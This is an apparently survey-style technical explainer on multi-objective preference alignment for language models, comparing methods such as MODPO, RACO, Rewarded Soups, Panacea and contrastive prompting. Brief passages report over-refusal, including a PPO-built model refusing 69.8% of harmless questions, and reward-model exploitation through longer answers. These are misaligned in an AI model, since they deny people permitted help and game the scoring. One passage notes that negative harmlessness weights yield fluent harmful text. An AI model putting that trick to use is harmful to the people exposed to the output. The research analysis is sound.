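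To compare MODPO with DPO loss weighting, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. Two existing reward models supplied the labels and scored the trained models. MODPO produced a better trade-off curve at both KL penalty strengths tested. They attribute this partly to MODPO learning one objective at a time instead of from two noisy datasets at once. Another reason may be that the test measured average rewards, and only MODPO's optimum maximises their weighted sum.

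### What the margin does during training

Every MODPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the margin changes only the size of the update. The update is small when the rejected answer scores much higher on the other rewards, because the loss is already low, and larger when the preferred answer scores higher on them too.

With one label per pair, MODPO therefore works partly as a soft filter that gives more weight to pairs on which the objectives agree. To reach the exact gap of 1.5 in the example, training would need some labels that favour B, on the same pair or similar ones.

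Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that needs no human comparisons at this stage. It randomly labels one answer in each pair as the winner and includes the rewards for all the objectives in the margin. The loss becomes −log σ(h − Σ_i w_i Δr_i), where h and Δr_i are the gaps between the randomly chosen winner and the loser. Since either answer is equally likely to be labelled the winner, the average loss is lowest when h equals the weighted reward gap. This version learns both the strength and the direction of each preference. Zhou and colleagues used it to train for relevance, factuality and completeness, with rewards based on specific kinds of error.

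A small w_k makes training sensitive to errors in the margin. Suppose there are two objectives, and the reward model for the other objective overstates the preferred answer's lead by 0.5 points. The margin is then too large by 0.5 × (1 − w_k)/w_k:

| w_k | Error in the margin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 |

An error of 4.5 can lower the predicted probability of the preferred answer from 50% to 1%, so the pair produces an unnecessarily large update. An equal error in the other direction nearly removes the pair from training. Dividing by w_k also makes the updates larger. With unlimited data, the final gap at w_k = 0.1 would be wrong by only 0.45, as in MORLHF, so the amplification affects training but not the ideal solution.

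Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *COS-DPO* that MODPO became unstable on a safety dataset, especially when w_k was close to zero. They suspect that MODPO also interacted badly with the prompt tuning in their experiments. Training on comparisons for an objective with a larger weight can reduce the instability. The version with random labels avoids dividing by w_k, but needs a reward model for every objective.

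### Pairs with conflicting labels

Developers with separate labels for each objective still have to decide what to do when the objectives favour different answers. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that treating disagreement as noise encourages averaging, and recommends also collecting the reasons behind preferences.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) argues that conflicting labels disrupt learning and lead to worse trade-offs. It describes the two losses on a conflicting pair as exact negatives of each other, but this is not true of the DPO losses, −log σ(h) and −log σ(−h). They push h in opposite directions, and the push towards zero gets stronger as h moves away from zero. With equal weights, a conflicting pair therefore pulls the model back towards the reference model's relative preference for the two answers. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it pulls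 h towards log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, however strong the underlying preferences are.

Removing conflicting pairs would avoid this but lose information about trade-offs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) tests this approach in a small example with two rewards. DPO missed large parts of the Pareto front when trained only on non-conflicting pairs, on one objective, or on labels from one combined reward. The result for the combined reward is expected, since a single set of weights normally gives only one trade-off. The paper's alternative, which also appears in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), treats one objective as primary and uses constrained optimisation to learn from preference data on all of them.

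*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (SIPO) creates new pairs instead. As Lee and colleagues describe it, SIPO trains one model per objective and mixes the models' outputs during generation to produce new responses. It keeps only those that are better than the originals on at least one objective and no worse on the others, then fine-tunes on the resulting pairs, where the objectives no longer conflict. However, SIPO uses the models' own implied rewards to judge which responses are better, so errors in those rewards carry over into the new data.

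### RACO: correcting the gradient

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the conflicting pairs and change how the model learns from them. Their method, RACO, needs comparisons for each objective but no reward models. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning. MGDA ignores the developer's weights, whereas RACO starts from the weighted gradient and adds a limited correction:

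1. Compute the gradient g_i of each objective's DPO loss and their weighted sum, g₀ = Σ w_i g_i.
2. Choose correction weights p_i, which are non-negative and sum to 1, to minimise G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ p_i g_i. This finds the correction that does most for the objective that would improve least.
3. Lower any p_i that is above w_i to w_i, and recompute G. Chen and colleagues added this clipping step to CAGrad.
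4. Update the parameters by subtracting the learning rate times g₀ + c‖g₀‖ G/‖G‖.

The constant c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets the size of the correction relative to the weighted gradient. For two objectives, step 2 has a simple closed-form solution.

Suppose the gradient for summary quality is (1, 0), the gradient for conciseness is (−1, 1), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows how much each objective improves per unit of learning rate when the step is very small.

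| Update | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted losses | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| CAGrad or RACO, c = 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| RACO, c = 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Weighting the losses improves quality but worsens conciseness. With c at 0.4, the correction removes most of that harm. All the correction weight is on conciseness, and clipping lowers it from 1 to 0.2. This has no effect because step 4 then rescales the correction to a fixed length. With c at 0.8, CAGrad sets the correction weights to 0.22 for quality and 0.78 for conciseness, which improves both objectives equally despite their different weights. Clipping lowers the conciseness correction weight to 0.20, and most of the improvement goes to quality again. The total improvement is also higher because the clipped update is longer.

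In the last row, conciseness accounts for 47% of the correction weights, compared with its assigned 20%, even though Chen and colleagues write that clipping prevents any objective from receiving more than its assigned importance.

Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO settles is Pareto-stationary and is also a stationary point of the weighted DPO loss with the developer's weights. RACO therefore has the same target as DPO loss weighting, which averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. Any advantage has to come from the path that training takes, from where it stops, or from reaching a better stationary point. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from small batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and the lack of a guarantee about how well results on a fixed dataset carry over to new data.

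### RACO's results

The main experiments used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human annotators had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. The two objectives conflicted on 60% of the pairs. On each of these pairs, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no update can improve both objectives.

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another method that needs no reward models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with five weightings and measured how strongly the trained models favoured the preferred summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models.

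The measure was σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)), averaged over pairs. On a conflicting pair, the values for quality and conciseness always add up to 1, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. RACO's improvement in both must therefore come from pairs on which the objectives agree. The conflicting pairs kept the other methods from learning as much from these.

RACO also had better trade-off curves when judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness. The advantage was largest with unequal weights. In a test of its effect, the clipping step helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made less difference near equal weights.

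The safety results were more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models on BeaverTails and used GPT-5.1 as a judge, instructing it to put harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons against the two baselines. With equal weights, it won more than half of comparisons in five of the eight model-baseline pairings, and its lowest win rate was 47%. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, its lowest win rate was 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that the baselines became slightly more harmless in this setting by giving up a lot of helpfulness.

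The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that the test used only 83 or 166 prompts. If so, differences of up to about 8 points from 50% could easily be due to chance. RACO also needed different values of c for different models (0.4, 0.7 or 0.8), so developers have another setting to tune.

### MO-ODPO: new pairs and weights in the prompt

The methods described so far mostly learn from a fixed set of answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this a significant limitation and describes online training as one solution, since the model can then learn from the answers it currently gives.

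Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, use this approach for several objectives. Their method, MO-ODPO, trains a single model for all weightings. For each prompt, it does the following:

1. Draw a random weight vector, rounded to one decimal place, and write the weights before the prompt.
2. Generate two answers with the current model.
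3. Score both answers with every reward model and add the scores using the drawn weights. The reward models see only the original prompt.
4. Label the answer with the higher total as preferred, and update the model with the DPO loss.

Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first wins by 0.76 to 0.48. With the weights reversed, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.34. The two preference labels don't contradict each other, because each prompt includes the weights that determined its label.

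MO-ODPO doesn't need a dataset in which people have judged the same answers on every objective, because each reward model can learn from its own data and then score any answer. However, training has to keep generating and scoring answers, which offline DPO avoids. The labels also omit the strength of each preference.

The random weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α determines how often training uses extreme or balanced weights. Gupta and colleagues found that the best value depends on the task. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. In summarization, with a high α, the model made nearly the same trade-off whatever weights it received.

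Instead of relying on fixed data, one can also choose which labels to collect. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) chooses one objective for each selected pair and collects a label only for that objective. In its experiments, reward models rather than human annotators provided 300 labels in each of six rounds.

### Controllable Preference Optimization: asking for a score

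Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, put target scores in the prompt instead of weights. A user might request 5 out of 5 for harmlessness and leave helpfulness unspecified. The model first learns to imitate answers whose known scores appear in the prompt. A DPO stage follows, in which the value of an answer is

R = Σ_i ω_i g_i, where g_i = −λ_i |p_i − c_i| if the user has set a target for objective i, and g_i = p_i otherwise

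Here p_i is the answer's score, c_i is the target, and ω_i and λ_i are weights. The answer with the higher R becomes the preferred answer. For example, let each ω_i be 0.5 and λ be 1. Answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and B scores 3 and 5. If the user requests 5 for harmlessness, R is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If the user requests 2, R is 2 for A and 0 for B, although B is more harmless. A target therefore favors scores close to a particular level, whereas a weight sets how much an increase in a score adds to R.

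The method needs scores for every objective on the same answers. Gupta and colleagues object that such data are expensive and that datasets for different objectives usually contain different answers. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings for helpfulness and honesty, and built a new safety dataset with 3,000 harmful instructions.

They trained Mistral-7B and had GPT-4 score it out of ten on a different test for each property:

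| Model and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The paper's headline average of 7.69 uses the best request for each test, so it is a reasonable measure of what the model can do if someone chooses the right request for each task. But no single request comes close to that average. A person trying to get harmful instructions also won't ask for harmlessness, so the developer would need another way to set the target.

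### HyperDPO: weighted losses for every weighting

Ren and colleagues' method, COS-DPO, which an earlier version of the paper called HyperDPO, trains one model on existing comparisons without generating new answers. At each step, it draws a weight vector w at random and minimises the weighted DPO loss for a model that receives w as an input:

E_w[ Σ_i w_i L_i(π(·|x, w)) ]

Because language models take tokens as input, small trainable networks convert the weights into a mask. The method multiplies the embeddings of eight artificial tokens by this mask and places the result before the prompt. The model can then respond to any weights, including ones it didn't see in training.

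Developers can also change the strength of the KL penalty after training. The DPO loss depends on β only through β log(π/π_ref). Multiplying β by c and dividing the log-ratio by c therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the new optimum is

log π_new = (1 − 1/c) log π_ref + (1/c) log π + a constant for each prompt and weight vector

With c = 2, the new model moves half as far from the reference model in log-probability. For language models, applying this at each token is only an approximation, because the probabilities must be rescaled to sum to 1 over whole answers. It also requires running both models.

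Ren and colleagues compared their single model with 11 separate models trained with weighted DPO losses for helpfulness and harmlessness. On Alpaca-7B, the hypervolumes were almost equal (0.1689 for the single model and 0.1687 for the separate models), but the single model took about 2.4 hours to train instead of 26. On GPT-2, the single model's hypervolume was higher (0.194 against 0.177). These hypervolumes measure how well the models predicted recorded preferences, not the quality of the answers they wrote. The results therefore show that one model can match or improve on separate runs at minimising weighted DPO losses. Those losses still average preference probabilities rather than rewards.

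## One model for many weightings

Training a separate model for every weight vector is too expensive when users want many different balances. Developers can instead train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards, or train a single model that takes the desired balance as an input. They can also steer an existing model with prompts, without any training.

### Averaging parameters

The simplest combination comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They make copies of one fine-tuned model, train each copy on a different reward, and average the parameters:

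θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + ...

Two objectives need two training runs, no matter how many weightings people ask for later. The averaged model is the same size as each of the models it combines, so generation takes no extra compute. However, serving several weightings at once requires a merged copy for each.

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of several models might not work. The method assumes that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the original models' scores. If two models score 2 and 6 for helpfulness, their equal average should score at least 4. Rame and colleagues found that this held when the models shared a pretrained starting point, which keeps their parameters close together. It fails for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues proved an approximate version only for a simplified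 case with quadratic rewards.

A comparison with MORLHF on summaries written by LLaMA-7B measured the area between each front and an ideal point (smaller is better). MORLHF did better on news articles, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for averaging. Averaging did slightly better on Reddit posts, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging thus came close to MORLHF with two training runs instead of a whole series.

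Shi and colleagues proved that the best model for a given weighting may not be any average of the specialists. Their example uses attention layers, which compare tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so the flipped model behaves exactly like the original. But the equal average of the two models has queries and keys of zero, so the layer can no longer tell tokens apart. Fine-tuning from a shared start is unlikely to produce such a flip, but the example shows that the behaviour of two models doesn't determine the behaviour of their average.

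Bone Soups, as Lee and colleagues describe it, trains each model on a mix of rewards before merging them. With β set to 0.7, one model trains with reward weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.3 and 0.7. The method then accounts for these mixes when it chooses the merging coefficients. Suppose it chooses them so that the training weights average out to the requested ones. A request for 0.6 and 0.4 then needs coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. A request for 0.9 and 0.1 needs 1.5 and −0.5, which extrapolates beyond the two models.

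The advantage is that the models being merged have already learned to combine the objectives. But the results depend on β. Lee and colleagues found that the Pareto front collapsed at some values, including 0.6, which the original paper recommends. This may be partly because of the merging coefficients. When β is 0.6, the same weighting of 0.9 and 0.1 requires coefficients of 2.5 and −1.5, which greatly magnify any accidental difference between two very similar models.

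### Mixing next-token probabilities

Shi and colleagues leave the parameters alone and combine the models' predictions. Their method, multi-objective decoding, picks the next token s that maximises

π₁(s | x, text so far)^(w₁) × π₂(s | x, text so far)^(w₂) × ...

This is the product form of the weighted-sum optimum, applied to one token at a time. The models need the same tokenizer so that they choose from the same list of tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. Every model runs at every token, so all of them have to stay in memory. If the specialists are low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons to one shared model, they take much less memory.

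Choosing token by token is only an approximation. Suppose two models both start an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", the first model gives explanation P 90% of the time and Q 10% of the time, and the second does the reverse. After "No", both always give the same explanation. With equal weights, the product for whole answers is 0.18 for each "Yes" answer and 0.40 for the "No" answer, so "No" is the best choice. The token-wise rule picks "Yes" because it doesn't account for the models' disagreement over later tokens.

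Imperfect specialists add another error. Shi and colleagues prove that the combined model falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C · L, where L is the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for a whole answer and C limits how far the specialists are from the reference model. The bound is loose for long answers. If a specialist's log-probability is off by 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, the error reaches 2 over 200 tokens. With C = 1, the bound is then about 11 points of reward. The bound covers only the product over whole answers, not the token-wise version.

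In tests with Llama 2 7B, mixing probabilities gave better Pareto fronts than averaging parameters for every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, mixing earned a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging. MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better than mixing did. On summaries, mixing generally did better than both averaging and MORLHF.

The two approaches differ more when the weights are outside the usual range. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the averaged model repeated a single word, while the mixed model wrote fluent and very harmful text. Anyone with access to a model trained for harmlessness can therefore use it to make another model more dangerous.

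Shi and colleagues also combined three existing models, one trained by imitation on code (7 billion parameters) and two trained with DPO for safety and for general quality (13 billion each):

| Model, or weights (code, safety, quality) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
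| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.6 |

Both mixtures reasoned better than any single model, but the one with nearly equal weights was the worst at coding. Developers still have to search for good weights, though they can do it without retraining.

Averaging and mixing both rely on the KL penalty used in training the specialists. In the medicine example, answer A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity, and B the reverse. Suppose a fourth answer, D, scores 0.8 on both. Without a penalty, the accuracy specialist always picks A and the clarity specialist always picks B. They would do the same if D scored 0.1 on both, so no rule for combining them could distinguish a good compromise from a bad one. With a penalty, each specialist assigns D some probability, which reflects D's score. Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this result,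 which matters for recipes that drop the penalty, such as *Magistral*'s.

### Adding parameter differences

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* trains two models per objective with DPO. One uses the normal labels and the other uses the same pairs with the labels swapped, so it learns to be unhelpful, for example. The difference between their parameters is the preference vector, φ = θ₊ − θ₋. Developers add these vectors to the base model:

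θ = θ_base + η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂

Each η sets the strength of one preference, and the η values don't have to sum to 1. Adding an objective takes only two more training runs. As with Rewarded Soups, the result is a single model that needs no extra compute at generation, and the method assumes that parameter changes learned separately can be added together.

Using both models in each pair worked better than adding only the changes from the normally trained ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25 and the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00. Part of this gain may come from a larger step, because the two changes in each pair pointed in roughly opposite directions (cosine similarity of about −0.7). If they are equally long, their difference is about 1.8 times as long as either one.

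The table compares methods on the same model, using scores from reward models. The last column is the share of harmless factual questions that each model refused to answer.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (PPO) | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors from DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors from PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

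The DPO version took 4 hours to train, compared with 31 for Rewarded Soups and 19 for *Safe RLHF*. The DPO version's low refusal rate seems to come from DPO rather than the vectors. The PPO version refused most of the harmless questions, while DPO-safe-first, which uses ordinary DPO on relabelled data, refused only 6.7%. The PPO vectors were also unreliable, as helpfulness vectors trained with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.999 for DPO.

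Vectors for different preferences can interfere. On Llama 3.2 3B, the base model scored −1.58 for honesty. Adding vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness raised this to −1.17, but then adding one for psychological support lowered it to −1.86. With an honesty vector added too, the model scored higher than the base model on all four preferences, though most scores were lower than in smaller combinations. Finding good values of η still takes a search on validation data.

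### Putting targets or weights in the prompt

Unlike these methods, a conditioned model is trained on the intermediate reward weightings that people may ask for. It needs only one set of parameters and one prediction per token.

Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, much like the first stage of Guo and colleagues' method. According to Lee and colleagues, it scores existing answers with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompts, and trains the model to imitate the answers. Requesting high scores at generation should then produce a high-scoring answer. A user who wants to set weights, such as "80% harmless", also needs a rule for converting them into target scores, and that rule requires knowing the range of each reward.

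Imitation is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it makes the model depend on the particular reward models that labelled the data. When Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with reward models not used in training, the front from Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the fronts from reinforcement learning methods.

Multi-objective control (MOC), the method that He and colleagues tested on the fishing task, puts the weights before the prompt and trains with PPO. Besides maximising the weighted sum, it penalises the model if its average rewards are far from the weights themselves. If w is the weight vector and R̄ the vector of average rewards, the penalty is

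max(0, MSE(R̄, w) − φ)

where MSE is the mean squared error and φ is the permitted deviation. This makes the response to a request more predictable, but it turns each weight into a target. Leaving out a constant factor, the effective weight on objective i becomes c₁w_i − c₂(R̄_i − w_i) while the penalty is active. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5, a user wants 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, and the current averages are 0.5 and 0.6. The effective weights are 0.55 and −0.1, so training makes the model less helpful, even if that does nothing for harmlessness. The rewards also have to be on a scale where 0.8 and 0.2 are sensible targets.

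MOC recomputes c₁ and c₂ during training with a rule like MGDA's, using the advantages instead of separate gradients. Training therefore needs about as much computing power as ordinary RLHF, and a 7-billion-parameter model fits on a single A6000 graphics card. In the fishing task, one MOC model reached well-spread points on the Pareto front, whereas separate runs on weighted sums had mostly favoured one reward.

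### Panacea: weights inside the network

Zhong and colleagues put the weights into low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a layer's parameter matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small learned correction. In Panacea, the corrected matrix is

W(w) = W₀ + Σ_j σ_j u_j v_jᵀ + s · Σ_i w_i a_i b_iᵀ

The first sum is the same for every user. In the second, each objective has its own pair of learned vectors, a_i and b_i, and the requested weight scales their contribution. The learned factor s is needed because the values of σ_j were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical weights. At each training step, Panacea draws a random weight vector, inserts it into all the adapters, and improves the combined objective for those weights.

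Because the weights sum to 1, W(w) is exactly the weighted average of the matrices for the extreme requests. With two objectives,

W(w) = w₁W(1, 0) + w₂W(0, 1)

Panacea's models are therefore parameter averages, as in Rewarded Soups, but Panacea trains the averages themselves, while Rewarded Soups trains only the extremes and relies on the averages between them also being good. However, Panacea's versions can differ by only one pair of vectors per objective in each matrix. This may be enough, since in preliminary tests an adapter with four such pairs did about as well as training all the parameters. Zhong and colleagues used Panacea with up to ten objectives.

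### MAESTRO: choosing which weights to train on

A conditioned model learns most about the weightings that appear most often in training. Both Panacea and MO-ODPO, by Gupta and colleagues, draw weightings from a distribution that developers fix in advance. For pairs of objectives, Lee and colleagues tested three Dirichlet distributions, with both parameters set to 0.5 (mostly extreme weights), 1 (uniform) or 5 (mostly balanced weights). A setting of 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where it made the front collapse and 0.5 restored it. Developers can't easily know beforehand which setting will suit their pair of objectives.

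Their method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. It starts from uniform weights and repeats this loop:

1. Draw eight prompts and a weight vector for each. Write the weights before the prompt and let the model answer.
2. Score the answers on every objective. Replace each raw score with a smoothed rank between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the batch that the answer beats, and take the weighted sum R of these ranks.
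3. Update the Dirichlet parameters so that weightings with a low R become more likely.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, generate answers, and compute an advantage for each objective from the raw rewards.
5. Add the advantages using the drawn weights and update the model with PPO.

Step 3 multiplies each parameter α_i by exp(−ηg_i), where η is a learning rate, normally 0.1 for two objectives. The estimate g_i is the average of (R − mean R) × (log w_i − expected log w_i) over the eight answers. If answers tend to do well when the weight on humour is high, g_i for humour is positive and α_i falls, so later batches contain fewer humour-heavy weightings. With η at 0.1, a g_i of 0.5 lowers α_i by about 5%. The ranks prevent a reward with large scores from determining the direction of this update.

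MAESTRO moves towards a distribution of difficult weightings rather than the single worst one, which could change abruptly from step to step. In the same ablation, it matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs.

The score R can also be low because the objectives conflict, even when the model is well trained. Suppose two objectives conflict completely and the model is already optimal for every weighting. With all the weight on one objective, its answers rank near the top of the batch on that objective, so R is close to 1. With equal weights, they rank in the middle on both, and R is about 0.5. MAESTRO would then shift training towards balanced weights, where the model cannot improve. A fairer measure would compare R with the best achievable value for each weighting, but finding that value requires training a model for that weighting.

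Conditioning also changes the effect of the KL penalty. A specialist is trained on its reward at full weight, while a model trained on all weightings of two objectives gets each reward at half weight on average. To the extent that the model's outputs don't depend on the requested weights, the same β is twice as strong relative to each reward. Lee and colleagues got better Pareto fronts by dividing β by the number of objectives, but these runs also allowed a larger total KL divergence, which may explain part of the gain.

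### Contrastive prompts

The contrastive-prompt method in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, called MCA, builds a promoting and a suppressing prompt for each objective in four steps:

1. Generate four answers to a question and score them with the objective's reward model.
2. Show the two best answers to a language model as examples and ask for another like them. Do the same with the two worst.
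3. Score the new answers, keep the two best and two worst overall, and repeat for up to three rounds.
4. Take the two questions with the widest range of scores. Give a strong language model the best and worst answer to each, and ask for an instruction that would encourage the good answers, and one that would encourage the bad ones.

The promoting prompt for helpfulness, for instance, asks for detailed explanations, examples and answers to likely follow-up questions. During generation, the model predicts the next token under every prompt, and MCA combines the predictions:

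p(next token) ∝ Σ_i w_i · π(token | promoting prompt i) / π(token | suppressing prompt i)

MCA favors a token if the promoting prompt makes it much more likely than the suppressing prompt does. The ratio of the two probabilities can be misleading on its own, because a token whose probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% has a ratio of 100, while one that rises from 20% to 40% has a ratio of 2. MCA therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token under the promoting prompt.

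MCA adds the ratios, whereas the product form multiplies them. Suppose one token has ratios of 4 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and another has 1.5 for both. With equal weights, the first token scores higher under addition (2.25 against 1.5) but lower under multiplication (1.41 against 1.5). Addition lets a strong objective compensate more easily for a weak one, and its result is not even approximately the optimum of a weighted sum.

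MCA worked much better on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, than on Llama 2 7B. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, prompts for helpfulness raised Phi-2's helpfulness score from 1.43 to 1.76, close to the 1.85 from PPO. Llama 2 rose from 0.47 to 1.03, far below the 2.68 from PPO. Llama 2's harmlessness score barely changed, from −0.17 to −0.03, while PPO reached 2.77. Adding MCA to a model already trained with PPO usually helped a little, though in one case helpfulness fell from 2.18 to 2.05. The reward models that scored these tests apparently also guided the writing of the prompts, which favours MCA.

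With two objectives, changing the weights produced a well-spread front from a single untrained model. A plain instruction to give "helpful" or "harmless" answers did worse than the full method, and so did using only the promoting prompts.

MCA reduces training but requires more computation during generation. Three objectives require six predictions per token, or four if they share one suppressing prompt, as they did on the Anthropic data. The method still needs a reward model for each objective and can exploit flaws in those models. The link between length and helpfulness score grew stronger with each round of prompt construction, so the paper uses only three rounds. Extreme weights also produced poor answers. With a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, Llama 2 replied only "Hi there." when asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick. This counted as very harmless, although a useful assistant would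 have refused and perhaps asked what was wrong.

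## Weighted-sum RL and contrastive methods compared in experiments

Only a few experiments compare reinforcement learning on a weighted sum with contrastive training for the same objectives. In most of them, contrastive training does as well or better, often with less compute. The main exception is an October 2026 experiment in which a PPO-trained model clearly beat a contrastively trained one. That contrastive method had beaten reinforcement learning in an earlier paper, so the ranking seems to depend heavily on the setup.

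### MODPO and MORLHF

MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum in theory, so any difference between them comes from training. Zhou and colleagues compared them in 2023 with 7-billion-parameter models. Their safety experiment used the same 10,000 BeaverTails examples as the comparison with DPO loss weighting. Two reward models again supplied the labels and the final scores, so both methods had the same known target. Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, with β at 0.1 or 0.5.

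MODPO's trade-off curve was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness, and MORLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to answer. PPO has to find good answers by sampling them, and refusals are easy to find.

With β at 0.1, the two methods achieved similar rewards at the same KL divergence. With β at 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models also moved slightly further from the reference model. Zhou and colleagues then trained on the original human labels and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare the outputs with the starting model's, and MODPO again had the better curve.

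The second task was to answer questions at length using passages from Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues paired overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness, and trained models at four weightings. MODPO performed best in all three pairings, most clearly with relevance and factuality. The reward models for these two give discrete scores, while those for completeness and overall preference give continuous ones. They think combining a discrete reward with a continuous one makes PPO's gradients noisier. In MODPO, the discrete reward enters only through the margin, which changes the size of each update but not its direction.

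MORLHF had maximised the same reward models that scored the answers. MODPO had instead learned overall preference from the human labels, so the scoring should, if anything, have favoured MORLHF.

MODPO was also much cheaper. The table shows the GPU hours needed to train one model:

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long answers | 9.4 | 34.0 |

In the safety experiment with reward-model labels, MODPO beat both DPO loss weighting and DPO soups, which averages the parameters of DPO models. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

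### DPO and GRPO on the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared DPO with GRPO for two objectives, less toxicity and more emotional awareness. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table shows average changes from the untrained models:

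| Training | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, both objectives | −0.020 | +0.029 |
| DPO, both objectives | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| DPO, toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness only | −0.146 | +0.083 |

DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO and raised emotional awareness nearly three times as much. But GRPO hardly changed the models, so it seems to have failed to learn rather than found a different trade-off. GRPO samples new answers and needs a score for each, while the human ratings covered only 1,761 existing answers. Unreliable scores for the new answers could explain the result. *GDPO* found that GRPO is also sensitive to how developers normalise several rewards.

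The experiment provides little evidence about conflicting objectives, because training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity almost as much as training on both objectives, and training on toxicity alone also raised emotional awareness.

How disagreements between raters were handled also mattered. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. In DPO training on toxicity alone, keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, taking a majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039. The spread across these three methods is larger than the gap between DPO and GRPO, although requiring unanimity also leaves less data.

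### How data and sampling affect the gap

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that compared the two methods using a single reward. It trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same data from five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

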